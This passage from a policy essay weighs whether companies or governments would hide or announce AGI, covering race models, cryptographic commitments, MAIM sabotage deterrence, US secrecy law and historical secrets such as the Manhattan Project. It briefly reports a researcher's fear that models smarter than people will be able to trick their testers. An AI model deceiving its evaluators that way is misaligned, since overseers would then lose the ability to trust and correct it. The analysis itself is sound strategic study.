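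In his own forecast, Aschenbrenner assumes that customers will matter more than ever. He thinks Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, 15 times the current rate, and $420 billion even under heavy restrictions. Much of that revenue might come from weaker models, so the forecast is compatible with a growing release gap, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company will soon lose interest in customers.

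Patel's argument is therefore strongest for a company that no longer needs new money to keep its research going. A company that still needs money has a reason to sell something each time it places a large order for chips. The argument is also mostly about release, and Patel uses it to propose making companies release models before using them to build successors. Announcing a system without releasing it would spare a company the work of preparing a product, but the company could still fear a backlash, since people can be angry about a system they have only read about.

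### What a silent company gives up

The most obvious drawback of secrecy is that it makes raising money harder. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that secret internal models are less likely than people think, because the laboratories need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and investors want to see revenue growing. A company could show its system to a few large investors under a confidentiality agreement. That may work for one round of funding, but each round lets more people in on the secret, and some of them will also have money in rival companies.

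Anthropic's stock market listing shows how a need for capital can lead a company to disclose information. The company began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Before the listing, it had to describe its business and risks in a public filing. Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic warned in an amended version that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning fell far short of announcing AGI, but it gave investors, and therefore rivals, important information about what was happening inside the company.

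Investors might not pay more for a company that announced AGI. When Anthropic revealed on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model, its shares rose by about 7%. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Still, a company cannot count on its share price to rise with each new capability and fall with each delay, which weakens fundraising as a reason to announce early.

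A company that withholds a system can also lose the lead it hoped to protect. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. He has an interest in making the company's caution look like a sacrifice, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim. But the danger is real, because rivals keep working while a company waits, and one of them may release something nearly as good. Anthropic had announced Mythos but withheld access to it. A company that hid its system completely would run the same risk and also lose the publicity.

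Recruitment gives companies another reason to disclose their results. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, and that rivals became more interested in those practices when candidates mentioned them. He is talking about conduct, but the same reasoning applies to research results, because a company can't attract candidates with an achievement it keeps secret. Automated research would weaken this reason to disclose, because a company with capable AI workers needs fewer new people.

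An announcement may also discourage rivals, whereas the argument for silence assumes it would spur them on. Economists have long studied races in which companies that fall behind become discouraged. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) traces this work to models from the 1980s, including those of Harris and Vickers, in which companies observe each other's progress and respond to it. To discourage its rivals in this way, a company has to let them see its lead.

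Some rivals may take more risks instead of giving up when they learn they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in a simulated AI race chose between safe and unsafe development. The experimenters varied how much private risk the unsafe choice could carry, and found that falling behind drove people to choose it. The result may not carry over directly to companies, which have directors, lawyers and engineers who can object to a gamble. But it gives a developer that cares about safety a reason to hesitate before telling a close rival that it is losing.

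Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public* that the lag between internal capability and public release intensifies the race unnecessarily. Once outsiders expect companies to keep secrets, silence doesn't reassure them. Rivals who know that a company has better models in private, but not how much better, may prepare for the worst.

### Getting credit without disclosing

A company that stays silent risks losing the credit for building AGI first. Centuries ago, scientists solved a similar problem by publishing their discoveries in scrambled form. In 1676, Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs. His rivals could learn almost nothing from the jumbled letters, but Hooke could use them afterwards to show that he had already had the idea.

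Modern cryptography has a better method, called a commitment:

1. The company writes down its claim and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the whole document through a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date.
4. When it is ready, it publishes the document and the random number, and anyone can run the procedure again to check that the fingerprint matches.

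Nobody can recover the document from its fingerprint. The random number stops a rival from testing likely sentences one by one. The company can't substitute a different document later, because in practice nobody can find one with the same fingerprint.

A company would prove more by committing to the file of its model's weights, the numbers set during training, than by committing to the sentence "we have built AGI". Committing to the sentence would prove only that somebody had written it. With the weights, independent testers could later confirm that they had the same file and measure what the model can do. This would show that the system existed on the earlier date, though not that the company had recognised it as AGI.

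Publishing a document's fingerprint removes one reason to announce immediately but leaves most of the others. A fingerprint gives customers nothing to buy, and an investor who wants to know what the company has built will still need to read the document. A single unexplained fingerprint would also invite speculation, which the company could avoid by publishing one every week, whether or not it had anything to hide.

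### What formal models say about information

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of how knowledge of rivals' progress affects safety. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

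Take two teams with complete enmity, *e* = 1, so that each thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose *s* = *μ*/2, up to the maximum of 1. If each knows only its own, it chooses *s* = *c*/2 as long as *μ* is no more than 2. If both know both capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead, again up to 1. If it chose any more, the other team could abandon safety and overtake it. The chance of disaster then depends on what the teams know and on how much skill counts, which *μ* measures:

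| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 2 | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

These percentages are calculated from the model's rules, not quoted from the paper. They illustrate its surprising conclusion that information increases the danger. Most of the added danger comes from teams learning about their own capability. An announcement instead tells rivals about the developer's capability, which the developer already knows. In the table, giving rivals this information raises the danger from 33% to 42% when *μ* is 2 and makes no difference on average when *μ* is 1.

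The average also combines opposite effects. With *μ* = 2, a leader of capability 1.8 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.9. If both capabilities become public and the rival is at 1.7, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1. If the rival is at 0.2, the leader can maintain perfect safety. In this model, publicity reduces safety in a close race and increases it when one team is far ahead.

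The result assumes that there is one winner, that safety always slows development, and that a disaster harms everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) also assumes that safe development is slower and more expensive, but in its basic model the risk falls on the developer that takes it, so each developer has a stronger private reason to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also treat what teams know as fixed, whereas a real company chooses what to reveal. If the race ends with AGI, an announcement comes too late to affect it, so their model applies to an AGI announcement only if the companies are still racing towards something more powerful.

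*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) focuses on uncertainty about rivals' capabilities. An announcement can have more effect when rivals are unsure what a company has built. If they have already guessed, the company reveals little by confirming it.

*Little Patents and Big Secrets* (2004), by the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao, also models the choice between patenting an invention and keeping it secret. In the model, a company has found a cheaper way to make something but has only weak legal protection. Disclosing the method gives rivals something to copy, but it also shows them how strong the company is, which may lead them to compete less aggressively. The company fully discloses a small invention, because rivals gain little by copying it, but relies mainly on secrecy for a large one.

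AGI would be a very large invention, and a company might struggle to prove that a rival was using its methods inside a private data centre. Under the model, both conditions favour keeping those methods secret. The model is less informative about whether to hide AGI's existence, because disclosure in the model gives rivals usable knowledge, and an announcement of AGI need not. If rivals believe an announcement made without evidence, the company can discourage them without teaching them anything, but if they demand evidence, it may have to reveal some of what it wanted to protect.

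*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a clearer reason to hide the system itself. It models companies that could agree to slow down, and it assumes that a company's internal capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. A longer delay makes breaking the agreement more tempting, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This result depends on rivals being unable to see a company's capabilities until the delay ends. If the company had to announce its systems immediately, its rival could respond at once, even if release was still months away. Secrecy is most valuable against rivals who are deliberately holding back, because they can still respond by speeding up.

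## Why governments might impose or encourage secrecy

A rival company can copy a laboratory's work, overtake it or hire its staff. A rival state can also hack its computers, recruit spies among its employees or bomb its data centres. A government that fears these threats may want secrecy even when the laboratory would rather announce AGI, and it has legal powers that no company has.

Governments, like companies, have reason to deny information to rivals, but a rival state can do more with the news than a rival company can. It can order its own firms to pool their chips, or divert a military budget to AI. A government may also want time to use a capability before anyone can defend against it. *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken's study of military secrecy, says that concealment delays an adversary's response. It also describes the opposite tactic, in which a state reveals just enough to make its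 rivals spend money defending against something they only partly understand.

The risk of theft is a weaker reason to hide AGI's existence than the risk of attack. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets most of what the owner spent years building. Foreign spies would learn from an announcement that the files are worth stealing, but they already have good reason to target the leading laboratories. An announcement would do more to raise the risk of attack, because a state that would never bomb an ordinary laboratory might consider it if the laboratory were about to give its country a decisive lead. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), lists concealing AGI facilities among the ways to make such an attack look unlikely to succeed, along with hardening them and making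 them quicker to recover.

### Conceal or reveal

Secrecy also has a drawback for a state, which cannot deter rivals with a weapon they don't know exists. The political scientists Green and Long (2020) examine this trade-off in long peacetime rivalries in *Conceal or Reveal?*. Revealing a secret capability can bring political gains, but it may also help an opponent counter it in a war.

In an earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Green and Long explain which capabilities a state risks losing by revealing them. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a secret method of disabling the enemy's missiles may not, because the enemy can find the flaw and fix it. They suggest that officials ask whether the state could replace the capability if it lost it, and how easily the opponent could counter it. A state should be most willing to reveal capabilities that are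 replaceable and hard to counter, and least willing to reveal those that are unique and easy to counter.

The essay contrasts a Cold War case of concealment with one of disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so Washington kept quiet. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. Other sources could replace the intercepts, and changing the communications of the whole Soviet air defence force would have been slow and expensive. Green and Long chose these cases to illustrate their reasoning, and much of the record on CANOPY WING is still uncertain, so the cases don't test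 the theory.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a war would do a country 100 units of harm, a secret capability would prevent 40 of those units, and the chance of war is 10%. If the country conceals the capability, its expected harm is 10% of 60, or 6 units.

| Share of the capability's value that survives disclosure | Harm if war comes anyway | Revealing pays if it cuts the chance of war from 10% to below |
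|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 96 | 6.25% |
| Nine-tenths | 64 | About 9.4% |

An AGI that breaks into foreign networks belongs nearer the first row. Its value comes from flaws that the other side has not noticed, and a single software update can close a flaw. Announcing the AGI would be worth the loss only if it made war much less likely. An AGI meant for deterrence, perhaps by designing new weapons faster than anyone else could, belongs nearer the second row. It can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. The rival could not catch up in weapons design by fixing a flaw, so the capability would survive disclosure, and even a small deterrent effect would justify disclosing it.

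The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because a state can announce the AGI and still hide the flaws the AGI has found. The rival would then know to check its networks, but not where to look, and checking everything would take years unless it had a comparable AI. So even for cyber operations, the theory is a stronger argument for hiding what the system has discovered than for hiding the system. The exception is a short period, perhaps some weeks, when a state wants to get into as many foreign networks as possible before their owners become suspicious.

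Green and Long also discuss revealing what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were real, and apparently fed it false technical details. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. In *Article Review 145*, a review of the 2020 article, Holmes (2020) likewise argues that a state can disclose an ability and keep the technical data to itself. AI suits this approach unusually well. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026, for example, let outsiders check what an unreleased model could do without teaching them how to build one. A government could publish similar evidence of an AGI's ability. A demonstration on a military problem would alarm a foreign military more than proofs would, but it would also reveal more.

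*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), part of an exchange about the article, discusses the danger that the technology spreads to others besides the rival. Secrecy also causes problems inside a government. Green and Long describe classified war games in which most players lack clearance for the secret programmes and have to trust that "magic pixie dust" will work. Holmes adds that a weapon tends to underperform when its users have never practised with it. If only a few dozen officials knew about an AGI, the rest of the government could not plan to use it or prepare for a rival's.

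### Why a threat of sabotage rewards hiding

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead into permanent dominance. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks and could go as far as strikes on data centres. If each side expects this of the other, neither should try to dominate. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike the nuclear doctrine, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds.

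A state can sabotage only the rival AI projects it knows about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that this gives each side strong reasons to be extremely secretive and to spread disinformation that understates its progress. China, for example, might mislead the United States into thinking China was further behind than it was. Arnold considers this rational for each state, although it would undermine the deterrence that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on.

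The leader has more reason to hide its project if sabotage would destroy only the project. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state would lose about as much by stopping development as by being attacked, since it loses the programme either way. Suppose a finished project is worth 100 to the leader and a hidden one has an 80% chance of being found and wrecked. Hiding then has an expected value of 20, compared with zero for stopping. Hiding remains the better choice unless the attacker would inflict at least 25 units of further damage, because an 80% chance of losing 25 cancels the expected 20.

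That calculation leaves out what a state may gain by stopping. Mutual deterrence slows both sides, as *Against racing to AGI* notes. If the leader values its rival's restraint at 30, stopping is better than hiding, even with no further punishment. But the leader would have to believe that the rival had stopped, and the rival has the same reasons to hide.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. They argue that states would spy on and threaten each other's projects anyway, and that MAIM would give them agreed warnings, inspections and gradual steps instead of sudden attacks. A state that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its rivals' suspicions and divert resources from research. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards accepting inspection.

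*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says this last argument is circular. A state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line, but it gets those inspections by threatening to attack when the rival crosses it. The state could instead make a threat unrelated to dangerous AI, but MIRI regards that as a kind of blackmail that states would resist. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. A handful of games is little evidence about real governments, but if sabotage would only delay the leading state, that state has less reason to stop and still has a reason to hide its work.

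Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the trigger for sabotage should be fully automated AI research rather than AGI, which they call a vacuous threshold. Under their version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a leader could announce AGI safely if its rivals could see that it was not letting the system build its successors. But the leader would have obvious uses for AGI in research, and its rivals would know that. MIRI also warns that progress towards automated research is gradual, so a rival may never find a moment that clearly justifies an attack. An announcement of AGI could provide that moment, which gives the leader a reason not to make one.

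Secrecy may not make a country safer. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals have, because they may then miscalculate. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. That belief could be wrong, so a country without such a capability could be attacked because its laboratories had stopped sharing their work. Hiding a real AGI makes a rival less likely to know about it, but more likely to rely on guesses.

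Some critics deny that AGI would give a country an advantage worth fighting over. James Fearon argues that it would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, since the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is sceptical of MAIM too. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt either country could win a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart, but reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If Fearon and Wildeford are right, and leaders believe them, announcing AGI is unlikely to provoke an attack.

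Other proposals would make an attack less useful, since a country that could recover quickly from sabotage would have less need for secrecy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand a rival's actions. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack.

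### What the law allows

American law gives officials limited power to silence a private laboratory. Under the 2009 executive order on classified information, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A model that a company trains with its own money does not qualify just because it is powerful. Officials could classify their own tests of the model or their plans for using it, but the company could still announce what it had built.

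The secrecy rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in private. In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case once the information had appeared elsewhere. The act might cover a bomb design that an AI produced, but not the AI itself. A similar rule for AI models would require a new law from Congress, and the courts would have to reconcile it with the First Amendment, under which they very rarely let the government forbid publication in advance.

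A contract avoids much of this difficulty because the company agrees to it. In return for money, computing power or help with security, a laboratory could do its most advanced work as a classified project, with cleared staff who risk prison if they reveal it. Defence contracts often restrict what a company may publish even about unclassified work. But the terms cover only the work under the contract, so selling the government access to an existing model does not commit a company to keeping that model secret. Contracts are therefore the most practical route to secrecy if the company wants it, but a weak one otherwise.

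The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government silence private inventors who never agreed to anything:

1. The Patent and Trademark Office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security.
2. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent.
3. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency asks.
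4. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years, while one who obeys can claim compensation.

The number of secrecy orders in force passed 6,000 in the early 2020s, and most were renewals. Such orders have been applied to academic computer science before. In 1978, George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device. After protests, the government withdrew it within months.

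A secrecy order could cover a new training method or chip design if a company applied to patent it. It would be a poor way to hide a trained model, because a company that relies on trade secrecy doesn't file a patent application, and the model's weights are a long list of numbers, which probably can't be patented. Even an order on the training method would only forbid the company from describing the method, and would be a doubtful basis for stopping it from announcing that it had built AGI.

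Officials can also ask developers for secrecy without a written agreement. A company that depends on the government for export licences, electricity permits and contracts has good reason to agree. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was silent at the government's request or by its own choice.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War is the usual example of a large technical project kept secret. It cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Officials hid the spending under vague headings in the Army's budget and told only a few congressional leaders, in 1944. When Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime waste, asked about one of the sites, the Secretary of War persuaded him to stop. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, after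 he became president.

Soviet intelligence knew far more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, independently gave them information as well. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expects that the Chinese government would similarly know about AGI while the American public would not. He thinks the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

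If he is right about China, secrecy would not achieve the purpose officials would give for it, though it would still protect the project from American voters, legislators and courts. A government that knew its main rival had found out would need a different justification for telling its own public nothing.

The history of the atomic bomb supports the case for a long disclosure gap less than its reputation suggests. The government hid the attempt to build the bomb for years, but it disclosed the weapon only three weeks after it first worked. The Army tested it on 16 July 1945, and Truman announced it on 6 August, hours after the attack on Hiroshima. Once the United States had used the bomb, it had strong reasons to publicize it, and within a week it published an official history that explained the physics in general terms and left out the engineering. This fits Green and Long's reasoning well,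 since Japan could not quickly counter the bomb and could not surrender to a threat it did not know about.

The comparison between the Manhattan Project and AI fails in several ways. The Army owned the project, the country was at war, and newspapers cooperated with official censorship. AI companies have customers, some have shareholders, and their researchers know what they are trying to build. Using a bomb also reveals it, whereas a government could use an AGI every day for intelligence or research without outsiders noticing. AGI could therefore stay secret much longer than the three weeks between the first bomb test and Hiroshima. On the other hand, Fuchs could give the Soviets only a design, and they still had to produce the plutonium. Somebody who stole an AGI's weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

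### Cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept its cryptographic discoveries from the 1970s secret for much longer. For centuries, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that they could in principle do without one. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second method soon afterwards.

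Researchers in the United States then made the same discoveries without knowing about GCHQ's. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, with a method similar to Williamson's, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised essentially the same method as Cocks. Their work became the basis of secure communication on the internet. GCHQ did not acknowledge its earlier discoveries until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

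GCHQ kept Cocks's method secret for 24 years, even though others rediscovered it after about four, which removed most of the reason for secrecy. So an institution that is silent by habit may keep a secret after it has stopped being useful. If the first AGI belonged to an intelligence agency, the public might hear of AGI from a second developer, and learn years later that there had been an earlier one.

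AGI would be harder to keep secret than GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography, mainly because of its size and how much it would be used. A few mathematicians could remember everything GCHQ had discovered, but an AGI needs data centres and a large staff, which foreign intelligence and journalists are more likely to notice. GCHQ also made little use of its discovery, partly because computers were too slow at the time, so it left few traces. A government would want to use AGI heavily, and each use could reveal it. Independent rediscovery is probably also more likely, because several companies are openly trying to build AGI, while only a few academics worked on cryptography in the 1970s. A four-year head start like GCHQ's would be very surprising unless the first AGI helped its owner slow everyone else down.

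### Bringing in the president

In Kokotajlo's account, a company would win the president's support for secrecy, so the government would not need to force it. If the project's leaders tell the White House nothing and an employee reports what they are doing, the president learns of a dangerous secret from a stranger and may shut the project down. But he will see the employee as a traitor if the leaders have already told him that the technology is too powerful to let China have it and asked for help with security.

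Kokotajlo thinks the arrangement would be stable once it began. The White House could help prevent leaks and discredit anyone who came forward, and probably no other part of the government could shut down the project against the president's wishes. The president would lack the expertise to judge whether the system was safe, but would hesitate to consult many outside scientists because each might leak.

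The argument explains why the company would talk to the president early better than it explains what the president would do next. He would have to announce that his country has AGI to claim a historic achievement, reassure allies or impress rivals, and he may value those things more than the company's lead. Truman kept the atomic bomb secret when he inherited the project, then announced it as soon as that served his purpose.

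The president might also take control of the project. The government has already restricted Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, so a company cannot assume that officials will leave its plans alone. A president convinced that AGI is too dangerous for China to have may also decide that it is too dangerous for a private company to run. The company's leaders would have to weigh the risk of losing the project because of a whistleblower against the risk that the president takes it after they tell him. Kokotajlo's prediction is more plausible when the leaders think a leak is likely anyway, or when they need something only the government can give, such as protection from foreign spies.

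Disagreement among officials would also make secrecy harder. Once the president is briefed, advisers, intelligence officers and the Pentagon soon become involved. Some would want to use the system, some would want to regulate it, and some might think the public had a right to know. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the president keeping the group small, which is easier with a weapon developed in a desert than with a system that much of the government would like to use.

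### The Super Intelligence Force and the channel with China

The officials a company would tell about an AGI now have a formal body. On 4 October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon technology official. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, and have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. They are also due to examine how companies report AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents.

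Parts of this fit Kokotajlo's picture. The force reports directly to the White House, and its head runs the intelligence agencies, whose work is secret. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "The risk of not being first is high". *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express, 2026) connects this remark with the administration's worry that regulation could weaken the United States against China. But the force is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and a consumer regulator would probably be less inclined towards secrecy than an intelligence chief. The force's announced duties don't require it to tell the public about a new capability or to keep one secret.

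The administration has also made it harder to tell from official statements which AI systems exist. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order that directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, so a federal press release about a new super intelligence system may now describe an ordinary chatbot. If the government did announce AGI, readers would have to judge the claim by the evidence rather than the name.

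After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios and Reuters reported. China's government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

A direct line for discussing incidents could reduce the danger Kreps describes, because a government could explain a suspicious burst of activity before its rival acted on a guess. But such a line does not oblige either side to disclose a new capability, and a state that feared sabotage would be slow to do so. If it did decide to reassure its rival, it could do so privately, and Beijing might then be officially told about an American AGI before Congress or the American public.

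## Why a developer with no rival might still wait

Companies and governments would hide AGI mainly from each other, to stay ahead of a competitor or surprise an enemy. A developer with no rival lacks those reasons, but it may still wait because it doubts its own results or fears theft or the public's reaction. It may also want to use the system in ways that other people would stop if they knew.

### When a developer has no rival

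A single developer might be so far ahead that nobody could catch up while it waited. Or the leading states might agree to build AGI in one joint project and stop everyone else from trying. In either case, the developer has no rival if other groups could learn about its AGI today, work as hard as they can, and still fail to build their own before the planned announcement. This depends on the length of the delay, so a company with a one-year lead has no rival during a three-month silence but may have one during a two-year silence.

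No company seems to have a one-year lead now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. So a developer would need a sudden breakthrough or a treaty to be without rivals.

A joint project could have no rival without being sure of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a secret system used only internally is harder to monitor than one with outside customers. Inspectors might have to rely on spies, whistleblowers, interviews or hacking to find it. If the project's members suspected somebody was cheating, they would act partly as if they were still in a race.

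The members would also need a rule about who may announce AGI, because the most reluctant government would set the date if all had to approve, and the least patient would set it if any could announce alone.

### Checking that the result is real

Scientists often stay silent while they check a result, even when no rival is close. On 14 September 2015 the LIGO observatory in the United States recorded gravitational waves, ripples in space that physicists had sought for decades. No competing group was close to detecting them, but LIGO's scientists and their partners waited until 11 February 2016 to announce the discovery. They spent much of those five months ruling out instrument faults and the possibility that somebody had planted the signal.

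A developer that suspects it has AGI must likewise rule out that the system had seen the test questions before, or that staff had quietly corrected its mistakes. If AGI has to manage projects that last months, as METR's definition requires, some of these checks may take months too. Even an AI that writes code much faster than a person can't speed up a clinical trial or a customer's decision. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the main constraint on frontier AI may now be evaluating and assuring systems rather than training bigger ones.

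The developer could instead publish its measurements immediately and ask outsiders to look for errors. Physicists at the OPERA experiment did this in September 2011, after their measurements suggested that particles called neutrinos had travelled faster than light. They later traced the result mainly to a loose cable, and two of the experiment's leaders resigned. The risk of similar embarrassment is a good reason for a developer to stay silent, but only while it seriously doubts its result. Once it is fairly confident, it can say that it probably has AGI and is still checking. Checking therefore justifies some weeks of silence, or a few months at most.

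### Bostrom on how long to wait

A developer may be certain that it has AGI and still not know whether the system is safe. In November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI described fears about unreleased models, and those fears would remain even if the companies had no competitors. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A developer that believed this could keep testing for a very long time.

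Bostrom asks how long a pause for safety should last. He considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth roughly 40 years.

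Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger, but people continue to die in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best wait in years is:

**wait = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe at the start and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is *m₀* (1 in 40) before the launch and *m₁* (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. In the model, the best choice is to launch at once if the formula gives zero or less. Otherwise, it is to wait until the risk is so low that further delay would lose more years of life than the added safety work would save.

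With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

| Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

A developer waits longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. There is little reason to wait if the work achieves little, and if it is very fast, the developer can soon stop waiting.

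Bostrom's fuller model gives a developer a stronger reason to pause once it has AGI. Safety researchers can then study the AGI itself instead of weaker systems, and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this "safety windfall" to bring very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for about another year, then slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best pause lasts months or a few years. He therefore advises developing AGI quickly and taking more time to deploy it.

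He also models safety tests that give the developer new information. In this model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes any single test 80% of the time, so the tests can identify a terrible system but can't prove that a system is safe. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

None of this requires secrecy, since Bostrom's pause delays only deployment at scale. But an announcement could make the pause harder to complete. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die every day, and if a developer announced a machine that might cure cancer, patients and their families would demand immediate access. Other people might demand a permanent ban, and one of the risks Bostrom lists is that a temporary pause turns into one. A developer that wanted to pause for exactly one year might reasonably expect secrecy to make that easier.

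Without a rival, nothing forces a developer to end a safety pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety, partly because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A developer with no competitor can always find a reason to wait another month. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even leaders with strong wills might delay, because they will usually be neither very old nor very sick and can wait decades, and their successors may also be willing to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad control over timing.

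Preventable deaths during a pause would result more from withholding the system than from hiding it. A developer that announced AGI in January and released it in December would deprive patients of the same eleven months of treatment as one that said nothing until December. But silence can add to the delay. New medicines need clinical trials and factories, and regulators told in January could spend the year preparing. The figure of 5 million deaths a month is an upper limit on how many deaths a month's delay could cause, because even an excellent AI would not prevent every death, and could not prevent many of them right away.

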